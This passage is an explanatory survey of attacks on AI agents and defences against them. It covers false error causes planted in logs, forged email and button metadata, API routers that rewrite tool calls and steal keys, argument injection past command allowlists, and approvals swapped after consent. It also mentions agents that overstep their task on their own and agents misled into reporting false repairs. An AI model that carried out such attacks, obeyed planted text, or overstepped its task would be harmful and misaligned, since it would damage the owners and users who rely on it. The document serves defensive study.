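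Many of the genuine injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several contained commands to delete all the files on the reader's machine. Google thought the deletion example it examined was unlikely to work, and it found little use of the stronger methods that researchers had already published.

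The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages, so the rise could be a handful of sites or several thousand. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases will miss the disguised, procedure-like wording that worked best in LogJack. A survey of public pages also could not have found the issue title at Cline, which was visible for about five minutes.

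## How can false data change the agent's action without any hidden instruction?

Suppose the stranger attacking the web shop stops planting commands and instead fills the delivery-note field with text that reads like part of an error report. According to the text, checkout has failed since the last database update because the payment module cannot work with the new version, and the previous version had no such problem. The text contains no instructions. As before, the shop's software fails to process it and quotes it in the log. The stranger sends a few hundred such orders, and the shop begins to return errors.

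The owner asks the agent to find and fix the fault. The agent reads the log, confirms that the database was updated last week, and restores the previous version. That version has a security flaw, which the database's makers published when they fixed it. The stranger stops sending broken orders, so the errors stop, and the agent reports a successful repair. The stranger can now break in through the flaw.

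This agent worked on the owner's task throughout, and its reasoning was sound given what it had read. The same effect may also explain the dangerous commands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose for itself after reading LogJack's poisoned logs.

### Replaced tasks and altered arguments

Decision theory offers a compact way to separate this attack from a hidden instruction. An ideal agent picks the action a with the highest expected value:

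a* = argmax_a Σ_s b(s) · U(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the server, b(s) is how strongly the agent believes the server is in that state, and U(a, s) is how well action a serves the owner in that state. A language model does not compute this sum, but the formula shows where an attacker can intervene. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to try to replace U, the owner's goal, with their own, or use a false fact to change b while leaving U intact. Once the agent believes that the update broke the checkout, the downgrade looks like the best action for the owner.

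The resulting harm can take several forms:

- The agent takes up a different task. It copies the customer table to an outside address, which has no place in a repair.
- The agent stays with the repair but picks the wrong action. It downgrades a database that was working.
- The agent picks the right action and supplies a wrong argument. The payment module really does need an update, and the agent installs it from an address that the stranger provided.

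Someone who compares the agent's commands with the owner's request would spot the copied customer table at once. They would need to know the real cause of the errors to object to the downgrade, and they would need to check the address to object to the update.

The definition by Siu and colleagues requires an instruction, so it does not cover a false cause. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an attack as text that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to settle. In its example, a user asks an agent that resolves disputes on an online marketplace to base the refund for a damaged item on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The buyer has no authority over that figure, so the claim is an attack whatever its wording. If the user had only asked what reason the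 buyer gave, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. Similarly, a customer of the web shop has authority over where to leave a parcel but not over the cause of a server fault.

### False causes in telemetry

Some companies already use agents for the kind of work the shop's owner wants done, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents rely on telemetry, which consists of logs, metrics such as processor load over time, and traces that record a request's path through a system. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

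*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an outsider can achieve through that channel. The attacker has no privileged access and does not know which agent or model the company uses. A program called AIOpsDoom explores the target's public pages and sends them requests that are likely to fail, with the attacker's text in places that tend to end up in error records. The burst of errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the text.

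The text contains a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that follows from it. The repair is advice, and a strict reader could call it an instruction.

The researchers ran the attack in AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud systems for testing such agents. They used three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs (ReAct and Flash) and two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). In each trial the attacker wanted one of three repairs: adding a software source that could supply malicious packages, returning a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. On average, the agent's final repair matched the one the attacker wanted in 90% of trials.

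The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). Among the services, it succeeded least often against the hotel service (82%), because an outsider could influence only the service's traces. Those traces recorded web addresses, and the encoding of the addresses garbled the attacker's text. Of the three repairs, downgrades succeeded most often (93%). Pasquini and colleagues think this is because a downgrade most resembles what an administrator might do.

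Ordinary injections all failed, even in the setting that was easiest for an attacker. The researchers attached a harmful repair to each of ten standard phrases for overriding a model's instructions and planted them the same way. In 53.6% of runs, the agent identified the telemetry as malicious. The agents accepted the harmful advice only when it came with a believable cause. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the false causes, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15%.

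A human reviewer might have missed these attacks too. The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied. These details made the proposed repair look better researched than it was.

The 90% figure probably overstates the danger to a typical server today. The test applications had no real fault to compete with the planted cause as an explanation for the errors the attacker had created. On a server with a real fault, the agent would also find evidence of that fault. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer model was more resistant. However, the attack did not depend on the alert. When the agent ran on a schedule instead, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to attack.

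### Removing visitors' words from the telemetry

An agent seldom needs a visitor's exact words to diagnose a server, and the same team's defence, AIOpsShield, relies on this. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield runs the attack program against the company's own application, with a harmless marker in place of the false cause. It then searches all the telemetry for the marker to find which fields an outsider can write to. A language model writes a pattern to recognise each kind of affected record, and the software checks that the pattern works.

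The shield sits between the telemetry and the agent and replaces the contents of those fields with labels. A username might become "User#12". The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that fifty errors came from one visitor. In the web shop, the agent would learn that an order had failed because of its delivery note, but not what the note contained.

The shield needed 84 patterns for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel service. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks, none succeeded, because the shield removed every planted text before the agent could read it.

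The shield also had little effect on performance in their test of ordinary work. Flash with GPT-4.1 tried 12 fault-finding tasks three times each, and succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without the shield and 17 with it. But those tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly set network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. If a checkout fails because a customer's name contains a character that the software cannot store, hiding the name also hides evidence of what caused the failure.

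The defence also depends on how thoroughly the marker covered the application during set-up. An update that introduces new log messages could add a field that no pattern covers, and some telemetry may have too little structure for any pattern to fit.

### Text that the model mistakes for the system's own records

AIOpsShield needs a clear boundary between what the server wrote and what the visitor wrote. A program can find this boundary from the punctuation of a well-formed record, but a language model may get it wrong. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploit this weakness.

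When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the sender supplies the body. Punctuation shows where each field ends. An attacker can write a body containing text that looks like the end of that email and the start of another from someone the user trusts. The mail tool escapes the attacker's punctuation, marking it as ordinary text, so any normal program still reads one email, but the model may read two.

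Choi and colleagues describe the difference from a hidden instruction in a formula. Let I be the instruction, T the data that the tool itself generates, U the data that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's text. The attacker always embeds A in U, written U‖A. A hidden instruction succeeds when the model responds as if A belonged to the instruction:

LLM(I, (T, U‖A)) ≈ LLM(I‖A, (T, U))

Agent data injection succeeds when the model responds as if A belonged to the trusted data:

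LLM(I, (T, U‖A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T‖A, U))

SQL injection requires exactly the right punctuation, but forged data can fool a model with punctuation that is only approximately right. GPT-5.2 accepted forged data in 35.8% to 43.3% of tests on structured records, depending on which characters were used, including some that a real parser would give no special meaning to. The tests did not cover server logs, but the result suggests that escaping protects less well against forged log records when a model reads the log than when an ordinary program does.

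The team forged three kinds of metadata in working products:

- **Element identifiers.** A browser agent numbers the buttons on a page and clicks them by number. The researchers wrote a product review that imitated a "Read More" button but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that was only collecting reviews would then make a purchase. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser were all vulnerable.
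- **Authorship.** A user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. A stranger's comment contains what looks like another comment, from the maintainer, and the agent runs the stranger's command.
- **Tool history.** The description of a proposed code change contains an imitation of the agent's own records, in which it has already fetched the code and received something harmless. The agent then accepts the real, malicious code without reading it.

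The forged authorship and the forged history both worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm before it clicked, but it said only that it intended to click an element. It did not name the element or give a reason, so the user could not tell a purchase from a harmless click. The coding agents also asked for approval and showed their reasoning, but this did not help much either, because they repeated the forged data and presented the command as the maintainer's advice. The user would have had to check the original page to discover the deception, and checking that page was the work they had given to the agent.

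OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily predict.

These demonstrations do not show how often the attack works, so the researchers also ran AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking, with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, 0.2% of 935 hidden instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. Part of this gap is probably because AgentDojo's hidden instructions date from 2024 and developers have since trained models to resist attacks of that kind, while the data injections were new. To inject false data, the attacker must know the format in which the agent receives its data, which is easy to learn for some products and difficult for others.

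Most of the added defences helped little:

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan first, then carries it out | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds a suffix that attackers cannot predict | 28.7% |
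| Progent | Applies rules to tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Tracks the origin of every value | 0% |

AlignmentCheck failed because the actions matched the request. CaMeL was completely successful, but the agent finished only 36.5% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

### When the right answer is on record

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon built their benchmark to study what they call task tampering, in which the attacker corrupts a decision within the user's task. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a supplier, a buyer or an outside contributor to a software project, and can write only where people in that role normally write. The attacker cannot see the user's request, so they cannot be sure that the agent will face the decision they want to influence.

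The benchmark removes that uncertainty by pairing each attack with a harmless task that leads the agent to both the attacker's text and the decision. The success rates therefore apply only when the agent reaches both, and a real attacker's chances would be lower.

The 90 cases cover office work, marketplace disputes and the upkeep of an open-source software project. In the software cases, the harm can be granting a contributor too much access or leaving a security finding out of a report. For each case, the researchers wrote attacks that seek the same harmful result by creating different false beliefs in the agent. The table illustrates these attacks with the inflated refund. It also gives the average success rate across five models, both without a defence and with DRIFT's isolator, which finds and removes manipulative passages in tool results.

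| Belief under attack | What the buyer's text claims | No defence | With isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds the cost of repair | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
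| The meaning of an observation | The $899.99 on display leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, the overall rates by model were 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% for Kimi K2.5, 12.9% for GLM-5 and 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The isolator is much better at removing text about what the agent should aim for than text about what is true or what a number means. In individual runs of GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the isolator fully removed 78% to 85% of attacks on the goal, but only 26% to 34% of attacks on observations and the current state. Rewording the attacks to avoid detection did not change this pattern. The models had a similar weakness. When they resisted an attack, they were most likely to call it manipulation if it concerned their goal.

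Other defences against overriding instructions were less effective. Spotlighting, which marks tool results as outside data, lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%. Repeating the user's request after every tool result lowered it to 10.4%.

Even the rates without defenses are far below the 90% in the telemetry study. The models differ, but so does what the agent can check a false claim against. In each of these cases, the user's request either determines the answer or identifies the record or procedure that does. The web shop's owner, by contrast, asks only for a repair, and there may be no record of the true cause of the errors.

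### Screening data by its origin

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) proposes checking tool results for claims that their source should not make. Before the agent reads a result, PIPES checks that each part contains the kind of information that belongs there and does not contradict or override data from a more trusted source.

In one example, a user wants noodles from the restaurant with the highest rating. One restaurant uses its tags, which should describe its food, to claim that its rating is now 4.9, when the platform's figure is 3.9. The tag fails both tests, so PIPES removes it. For data with fixed fields, developers can write down in advance who controls each field and what it should contain. For emails and web pages, a language model judges from the agent's earlier steps what the agent expected to find. For instance, an agent that opens an inbox to get a login code from GitHub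 has no reason to accept one from another sender.

The researchers tested PIPES against an attacker model that could read the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdicts, and could try each attack up to ten times. Across six sets of tasks, PIPES cut the attacks' average success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% when the agent used Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% when it used GPT-5.6 Luna. Average scores on ordinary tasks were slightly higher with PIPES than without it, at 92.5% compared with 90.6% for Gemma and 86.5% compared with 84.0% for Luna.

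These are strong results against an attacker who could adapt, though each set contained only 20 to 69 attacks. The attacker and the screening both used Gemma, so a more capable attacker might find wordings that get through.

PIPES does not test whether a statement is true. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and does not contradict more trusted data. In the web shop, a rule that delivery notes may contain only delivery instructions would remove the story about the database update. But the stranger could also mislead the agent with accurate records. If hundreds of deliberately broken orders fail in the payment module, the server accurately records those failures, and the agent may conclude that the module is at fault. Something similar happened in the telemetry study, where, in 42.9% of the runs with ordinary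 injections, the agent ignored the planted text but still proposed an unrelated repair, typically for the errors that the attack program had caused.

### Harm through permitted actions

Administrators have good reasons to add software sources, return to earlier versions and change security settings. An agent that could do none of these things could not fix many real faults. The harmful repairs in the telemetry study were therefore all of a kind that a repair agent may rightly have permission to make.

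Limits on which tools an agent may use do little against such actions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Progent and the full version of DRIFT, which also compares tool calls with a plan. In the runs they examined, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 issued 173 harmful calls under these defences, which blocked 11. All 11 blocks came from checks on a call's arguments. The harmful calls used tools that the task required, so checks on the choice of tool blocked none.

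Rules about arguments can prevent some of the damage. If the host installs software only from a fixed list of sources, the agent cannot install anything from the stranger's source. The rule still allows the database downgrade as long as an approved source offers the old version. The administrator could forbid downgrades, but then the agent could not make the correct repair when an update really does break the checkout.

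## How can a request be altered after the model has chosen an action?

Suppose the web shop's agent reads an accurate log, finds that an image library is missing and asks to install it. The model has chosen the right action, but the host has not yet carried it out. The tool call first travels from the model provider's servers to the harness, sometimes through another company that can rewrite it. If the harness asks the owner for approval, the call can change after the owner answers and before the call runs. A program then interprets the arguments, and it may treat a piece of text as an option that changes what the command does.

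### Routers that rewrite tool calls

An API router is a service that accepts requests for many models at one address and forwards each to a provider. Developers use routers to have one key and one bill, to save money, or to reach models not sold in their country. They set one up by replacing the provider's address in the harness with the router's.

The harness then opens an encrypted connection that ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection, and handles the reply the same way in reverse. Encryption keeps outsiders out of both connections, but the router can read everything sent through them. It can change the package name in an installation command and pass on a call that is still correctly formed. A request may also pass through several routers, and the user typically configures only the first and cannot see the rest,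 according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full study, describes the procedure. The researchers registered an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that involve shell commands, package installations and file changes. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

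One of the paid routers and eight of the free ones altered calls. Two of the nine hid this. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests, and the other altered calls only in Rust or Go projects where the agent appeared to be running commands without asking its user. A short test would have missed the alterations by both, so other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

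Liu and colleagues also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use reveals a theft. Seventeen free routers used at least one of the planted Amazon cloud keys, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. A router that only copies keys leaves the traffic unchanged, so its users see no sign of the theft.

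An honest operator can pass on traffic that somebody else controls. The researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and strangers built them into their routing chains. Traffic from 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex passed through the decoys, exposing 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so one rewritten call would have been enough to run an attacker's command. In March 2026, attackers also published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router.

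The nine malicious routers do not show how common such routers are across the whole market. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. Their routers had English interfaces and took cards or PayPal, whereas most of the sample in *Your Agent Is Mine* came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues also sent separate, harmless requests, which might not have triggered an injection that activates only in a long agent session. Four routers did return tool calls although the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

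### Why training the model does not help

A developer can train a model to ignore planted instructions and to doubt false error reports. Neither ability matters if the router discards what the model wrote. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, describe the router as a function. Let y be the model's reply, q the request that the harness sent and h the earlier exchange. The harness receives

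ỹ = ρ(q, h, y)

In the simplest attack, the router replaces the whole reply with the attacker's tool call a⁺:

ρ₁(q, h, y) = a⁺

The right-hand side does not contain y, the model's output, so using a better model does not change what the harness receives. The model may detect something odd in the next round, when the result of the command comes back, but by then the host has run the command, and the router can edit the result too.

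Fu and colleagues tested this by writing 400 harmful tool calls by hand and inserting each one once into each of three programming tasks. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode ran all of them, even when the router rewrote the model's explanation to fit the new command. Changing the model behind Claude Code made no difference. The damage was not obvious from the agent's work, because its success rate on the tasks fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

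The agents' cautious settings failed too. Claude Code has a planning mode in which it is supposed only to read, but that restriction was an instruction to the model, so it could not stop a call that the model never wrote. Other settings ask a model to review each action, but the review request went through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out the setting in which Claude Code repeatedly asks a person for approval, so their results do not show how many calls an attentive user would have stopped.

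Some software will execute a tool without the model taking a turn, so an attacker doesn't need a reply to alter. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, researchers found this behavior in three commercial systems for running agents, one of which accepted a tool call that the caller had written by hand.

### Defences against a malicious router

Liu and colleagues used attack samples they had generated to test three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. One of these, a policy gate, used an approved list to block every command that fetched files from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package. It stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. But it stopped no attacks when the attacker knew about the gate and either hosted the harmful file on an approved site or had it run from a script already on the machine.

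Their second defence scored each call for signs of danger. It flagged 89.0% of plain rewrites, 50.0% of swapped package names and 6.7% of harmless calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it flagged 43.5% of plain rewrites and almost none of the swaps. The researchers also logged every response, which helps to identify afterwards the sessions a bad router handled but doesn't prevent attacks.

A similar approved list did much worse in the tests by Fu and colleagues, stopping between 31% and 44% of harmful calls. The difference probably comes from the samples. Many of the 400 calls were used to write faulty code or edit a file, and such calls may contain no website or package name for the list to check. Review by a separate model, contacted directly so that the router could not interfere, stopped between 39% and 64% of harmful calls. Between 9% and 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless,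 depending on the reviewer and the attack.

All these defences rely on guessing from the call alone whether somebody has changed it. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider instead sign the tool's name and arguments, so that the harness can verify them before acting. They knew of no major provider that offered this. A signature would expose an altered call but would not stop a router from copying the secrets in a request.

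In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that does not depend on the provider. Their router, AEGIS, handles requests and replies inside an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The enclave hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program running there. The user's software compares this with the fingerprint of the published code and sends nothing until they match. AEGIS blocked rewritten commands, swapped packages, delayed attacks and the copying of secrets, and it added about six milliseconds per request. The protection works only if the enclave hardware is sound, router operators adopt the design, and users refuse routers without it.

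### Approved commands with unapproved arguments

Once a genuine call has reached the harness, its arguments can still make it do something unexpected. Many harnesses let a list of supposedly safe commands run without approval, such as those that search files or show a project's history. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in October 2025, describes how the company's testers got past such lists in three popular agents, which it does not name. In each, a single prompt was enough to run code of the testers' choice. They used argument injection, in which an attacker influences the arguments of a listed command so that it does something the list was meant to prevent.

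One agent's approved commands included running a project's tests. The testing program has an option that hands the work to another program, and the harness did not check options. Another agent filtered the best-known dangerous options, but the testers found less familiar ones in two approved programs. They used the first program to write a file and the second to execute it. The GitHub assistant that the IBM team attacked had the same kind of gap in its list.

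The remaining agent gave the model a search tool instead of letting it write commands. The harness put the model's search term into a command. When the term had the form of a command-line option, the search program treated it as one and started another program. Training the model to avoid dangerous commands would have done little good, because the call it made was a search for that exact text.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three widely used toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks whether a call's arguments are allowed before running it.

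Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main protection, because it limits the damage when a check on the arguments fails. For developers who cannot use one, it recommends giving each tool its own handler, which validates the input and places a separator before it. Many command-line programs treat everything after this separator as data, so a search term cannot be mistaken for an option. The handler should also start the program directly instead of passing a command line to a shell, which would interpret special characters. Trail of Bits also advises developers to shorten their lists of safe commands, compare them with public catalogues of programs that attackers misuse, log every command, and ask the user again when a chain of calls looks suspicious.

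A separator keeps data from being read as an option, but it doesn't check the data. If the web shop's agent has a tool for deleting old log files, the handler can ensure that the argument is read as a file name, but somebody still has to decide which files the tool may delete.

### When an approval covers something else

An approval prompt shows a person the call before it runs, but this may not stop the request from being altered. Kodathala and colleagues compare the prompt with the confirmation that a bank requires for an online payment. European rules tie the confirmation code to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid. The payer must also see the amount and the payee. Many agents' approvals lack one or both of these protections.

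Two different actions can look the same on screen. The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user a question through a form, and the server writes the text. Kodathala and colleagues created two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another, that produced identical forms. Both payments went through after the user's software accepted the forms.

Showing the owner an accurate call doesn't help if its arguments can change afterwards. LangGraph and Agno, two frameworks for building agents, store a paused call and execute whatever the stored state contains when the run resumes. Someone with access to that state can therefore let the owner approve one command and then run another. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight agent systems for this weakness. Four let the action change after approval, and a fifth did so only for an attacker who could write to its stored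 sessions. The other three prevented such changes, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, which rejects a resumed call if its arguments differ from those approved.

### Binding the approval to the exact effect

To test a remedy, the same team built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a gateway on a separate machine that the agent cannot control. Suppose the web shop's agent wants to email a fault report to the owner's hosting company:

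1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, which writes it in a standard form Δ. This form includes the tool, every argument and every recipient. The gateway computes a short fingerprint, h = H(Δ), where H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result.
2. The gateway builds an approval card from Δ and shows it on the owner's phone. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.
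3. If the owner approves, the phone signs a message that contains h and a number valid for this approval only.
4. The gateway executes its stored copy of Δ, once. If the agent submits different arguments Δ′, then H(Δ′) ≠ h and the gateway refuses.

The card makes invisible characters visible and lists every recipient in its title. In one test, the agent added a hidden copy of an email to an attacker's address and left this out of its description. The researchers asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the email. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description, one giving the reason "The action matches the user's request exactly", but refused it when they read the card.

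Kodathala and colleagues then ran 27,108 trials in which a fully compromised agent tried one scripted trick at a time on a simulated approver. The table gives results for a version of the approver that reads the main fields of a card and misses differences at rates the researchers assumed.

| What the agent does | Weaker arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | With ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the expected email but sends it to the attacker (narration forgery) | The agent writes the card | 100% | 10% |
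| Changes the arguments after approval (substitution) | The approval covers a session, not a call | 100% | 0% |
| Uses one approval to make an $80 payment twice (replay) | The approval covers a session, not a call | 100% | 0% |
| Makes ten $50 payments, each too small to need approval (splitting) | No limit on the total | 100% | 0%, with a limit on the total |
| Sends up to 30 requests until one gets through (flooding) | No limit on requests | 100% | 45–60%, with limits on requests |

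The zero results for substitution and replay do not depend on the approver's attention, because the gateway cannot apply an approval to a different call or use it twice. The team also proved these two properties in a formal model of the design. But without a limit on the total, splitting succeeded under ASU as well, because the gateway never requested approval for the small payments.

How well ASU protects against forged narration depends on what the approver reads. In a separate test on 609 attacks built from the AgentDojo tasks, forged descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card. With ASU, the rate fell to 3% for a simulated approver who compared the card with the task. It stayed at 54% for one who believed the agent's explanation, but fell to 5% once the researchers removed that explanation from the card.

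Language models did better than that credulous approver. Across 23 attacks, the 15 models caught 30% when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the cards, with or without the explanation. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on cards, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text that looked like a mistake. Nobody has yet run the experiment with people, so we don't know how much the cards would help a busy shop owner.

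The separate phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own machine worked as well in nearly every case, but the experiments never let the attacker take over that machine's display. The phone matters if an attacker does so, or if the owner later has to prove what they approved. The phone also has a weakness. It signs the fingerprint without displaying it, so the owner relies on the gateway's web page to show the matching card.

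Several attacks still work. Flooding succeeded about half the time, even without the fatigue of an owner who answers such requests every day. An agent could also write a false entry into its memory by claiming that the user had asked for it, because the policy allowed entries requested by the user without approval. The database downgrade from the earlier example would also pass, because the card would accurately name the database and the old version, and an owner who believed the agent's diagnosis would approve it.

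## Why enforce limits on the host instead of relying on the agent to refuse?

The owner of the web shop could leave the server as it is and trust the agent to recognise a stranger's request and refuse it. Developers have worked hard to make this possible, and current models refuse far more often than those of 2024. Many researchers and security teams still want something outside the model to enforce the limits that matter most. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

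1. The model reads the attacker's text and the rules against obeying it in the same input.
2. Its resistance to that text is therefore a matter of probability.
3. An attacker can try again, and can change the attack after each failure.
4. Some substitutions never pass through the model.
5. So if a limit has to hold, something must enforce it where the attacker's text has no influence.

The conclusion applies only to limits that must hold, such as "the customer table never leaves this server".

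### Rules and attacks in the same input

AWS warns customers that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data in a single context. The developer's rules are in that context too, so an attacker who guesses a rule like "never follow commands found in a log" can write a log line containing a reason to make an exception.

Part of this weakness comes from an ability users want. Agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and one summarising a fault report may rightly decide to read a related report as well. They compare this to software that loads extra code while running. Browsers do so on most web pages, but a browser has a record of the address each script came from and restricts the script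 accordingly. An agent usually has no dependable record of where an instruction came from and no reliable way to restrict what the instruction can affect.

Developers can avoid the shared input by splitting the agent. AWS recommends separating the agent that carries out trusted actions from the one that reads outside text, and giving the reading agent read-only access. CaMeL, which stopped every data injection in the tests by Choi and colleagues, has the agent write a program for the task so that other software can check how data moves through it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that splitting lets an attacker reach the main agent through a helper's summary if the main agent trusts that summary more than the raw text.

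The premise is therefore true of most of today's agents, though not of every possible agent. The exceptions are also consistent with the conclusion, because in a split design ordinary software outside the model keeps the texts separate.

### Defences inside the agent

When the texts do share an input, developers try to influence how the model responds to them. They have several methods:

- They add wording to the prompt, for example marks that show which text to trust, or a repetition of the user's request after each tool result.
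- They train the model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. They can also train it to rank instructions, so that the developer's come before the user's, and the user's before anything in a tool result.
- They place a classifier, usually a small model, in front of the agent to flag text that resembles an attack.
- They have a second language model judge each action before the harness passes it on.
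- They set a hidden test. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably changed what the model was doing.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge Claude's actions. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of actions that overstep Claude's task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The 83% figure covers cases where Claude oversteps on its own initiative, so it may not apply to attacks.

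An attacker can exploit commands that a judge considers normal. In July 2026, NVIDIA's team of in-house attackers published *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, based on six months of testing. The team found that judges tend to accept commands that run a project's tests or install a package, because programmers use them all the time. Either kind of command can run an attacker's code.

### Attacks designed for the defence

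Developers often test these defences with a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The researchers attacked agents mainly with an automated search. A language model rewrites a planted text in several ways, and a program tries each version on the defended agent and scores the result. The best versions become the starting point for the next round. For some defences, the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to propose better texts. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

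| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
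| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether the text makes a model forget a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

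Of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the rest against prompt injection. Most had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Many of the successful texts did not tell the agent to abandon its task. One presented the attacker's action as a credential check that the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little against such a text, because the agent is still trying to fulfil that request. MELON runs the agent a second time with only the task of summarising what it read, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls as before. The search defeated MELON with a text that told any system doing a summary to skip the instructions.

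Attackers reached these percentages after many tries. They could query the defended system freely, and when the defence was a classifier, they received a confidence score after each attempt. The stranger attacking the web shop has no such access to the owner's agent, but could practise on a copy if they knew which model and defence the owner used. Nasr and colleagues did not study how much the attacks cost. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

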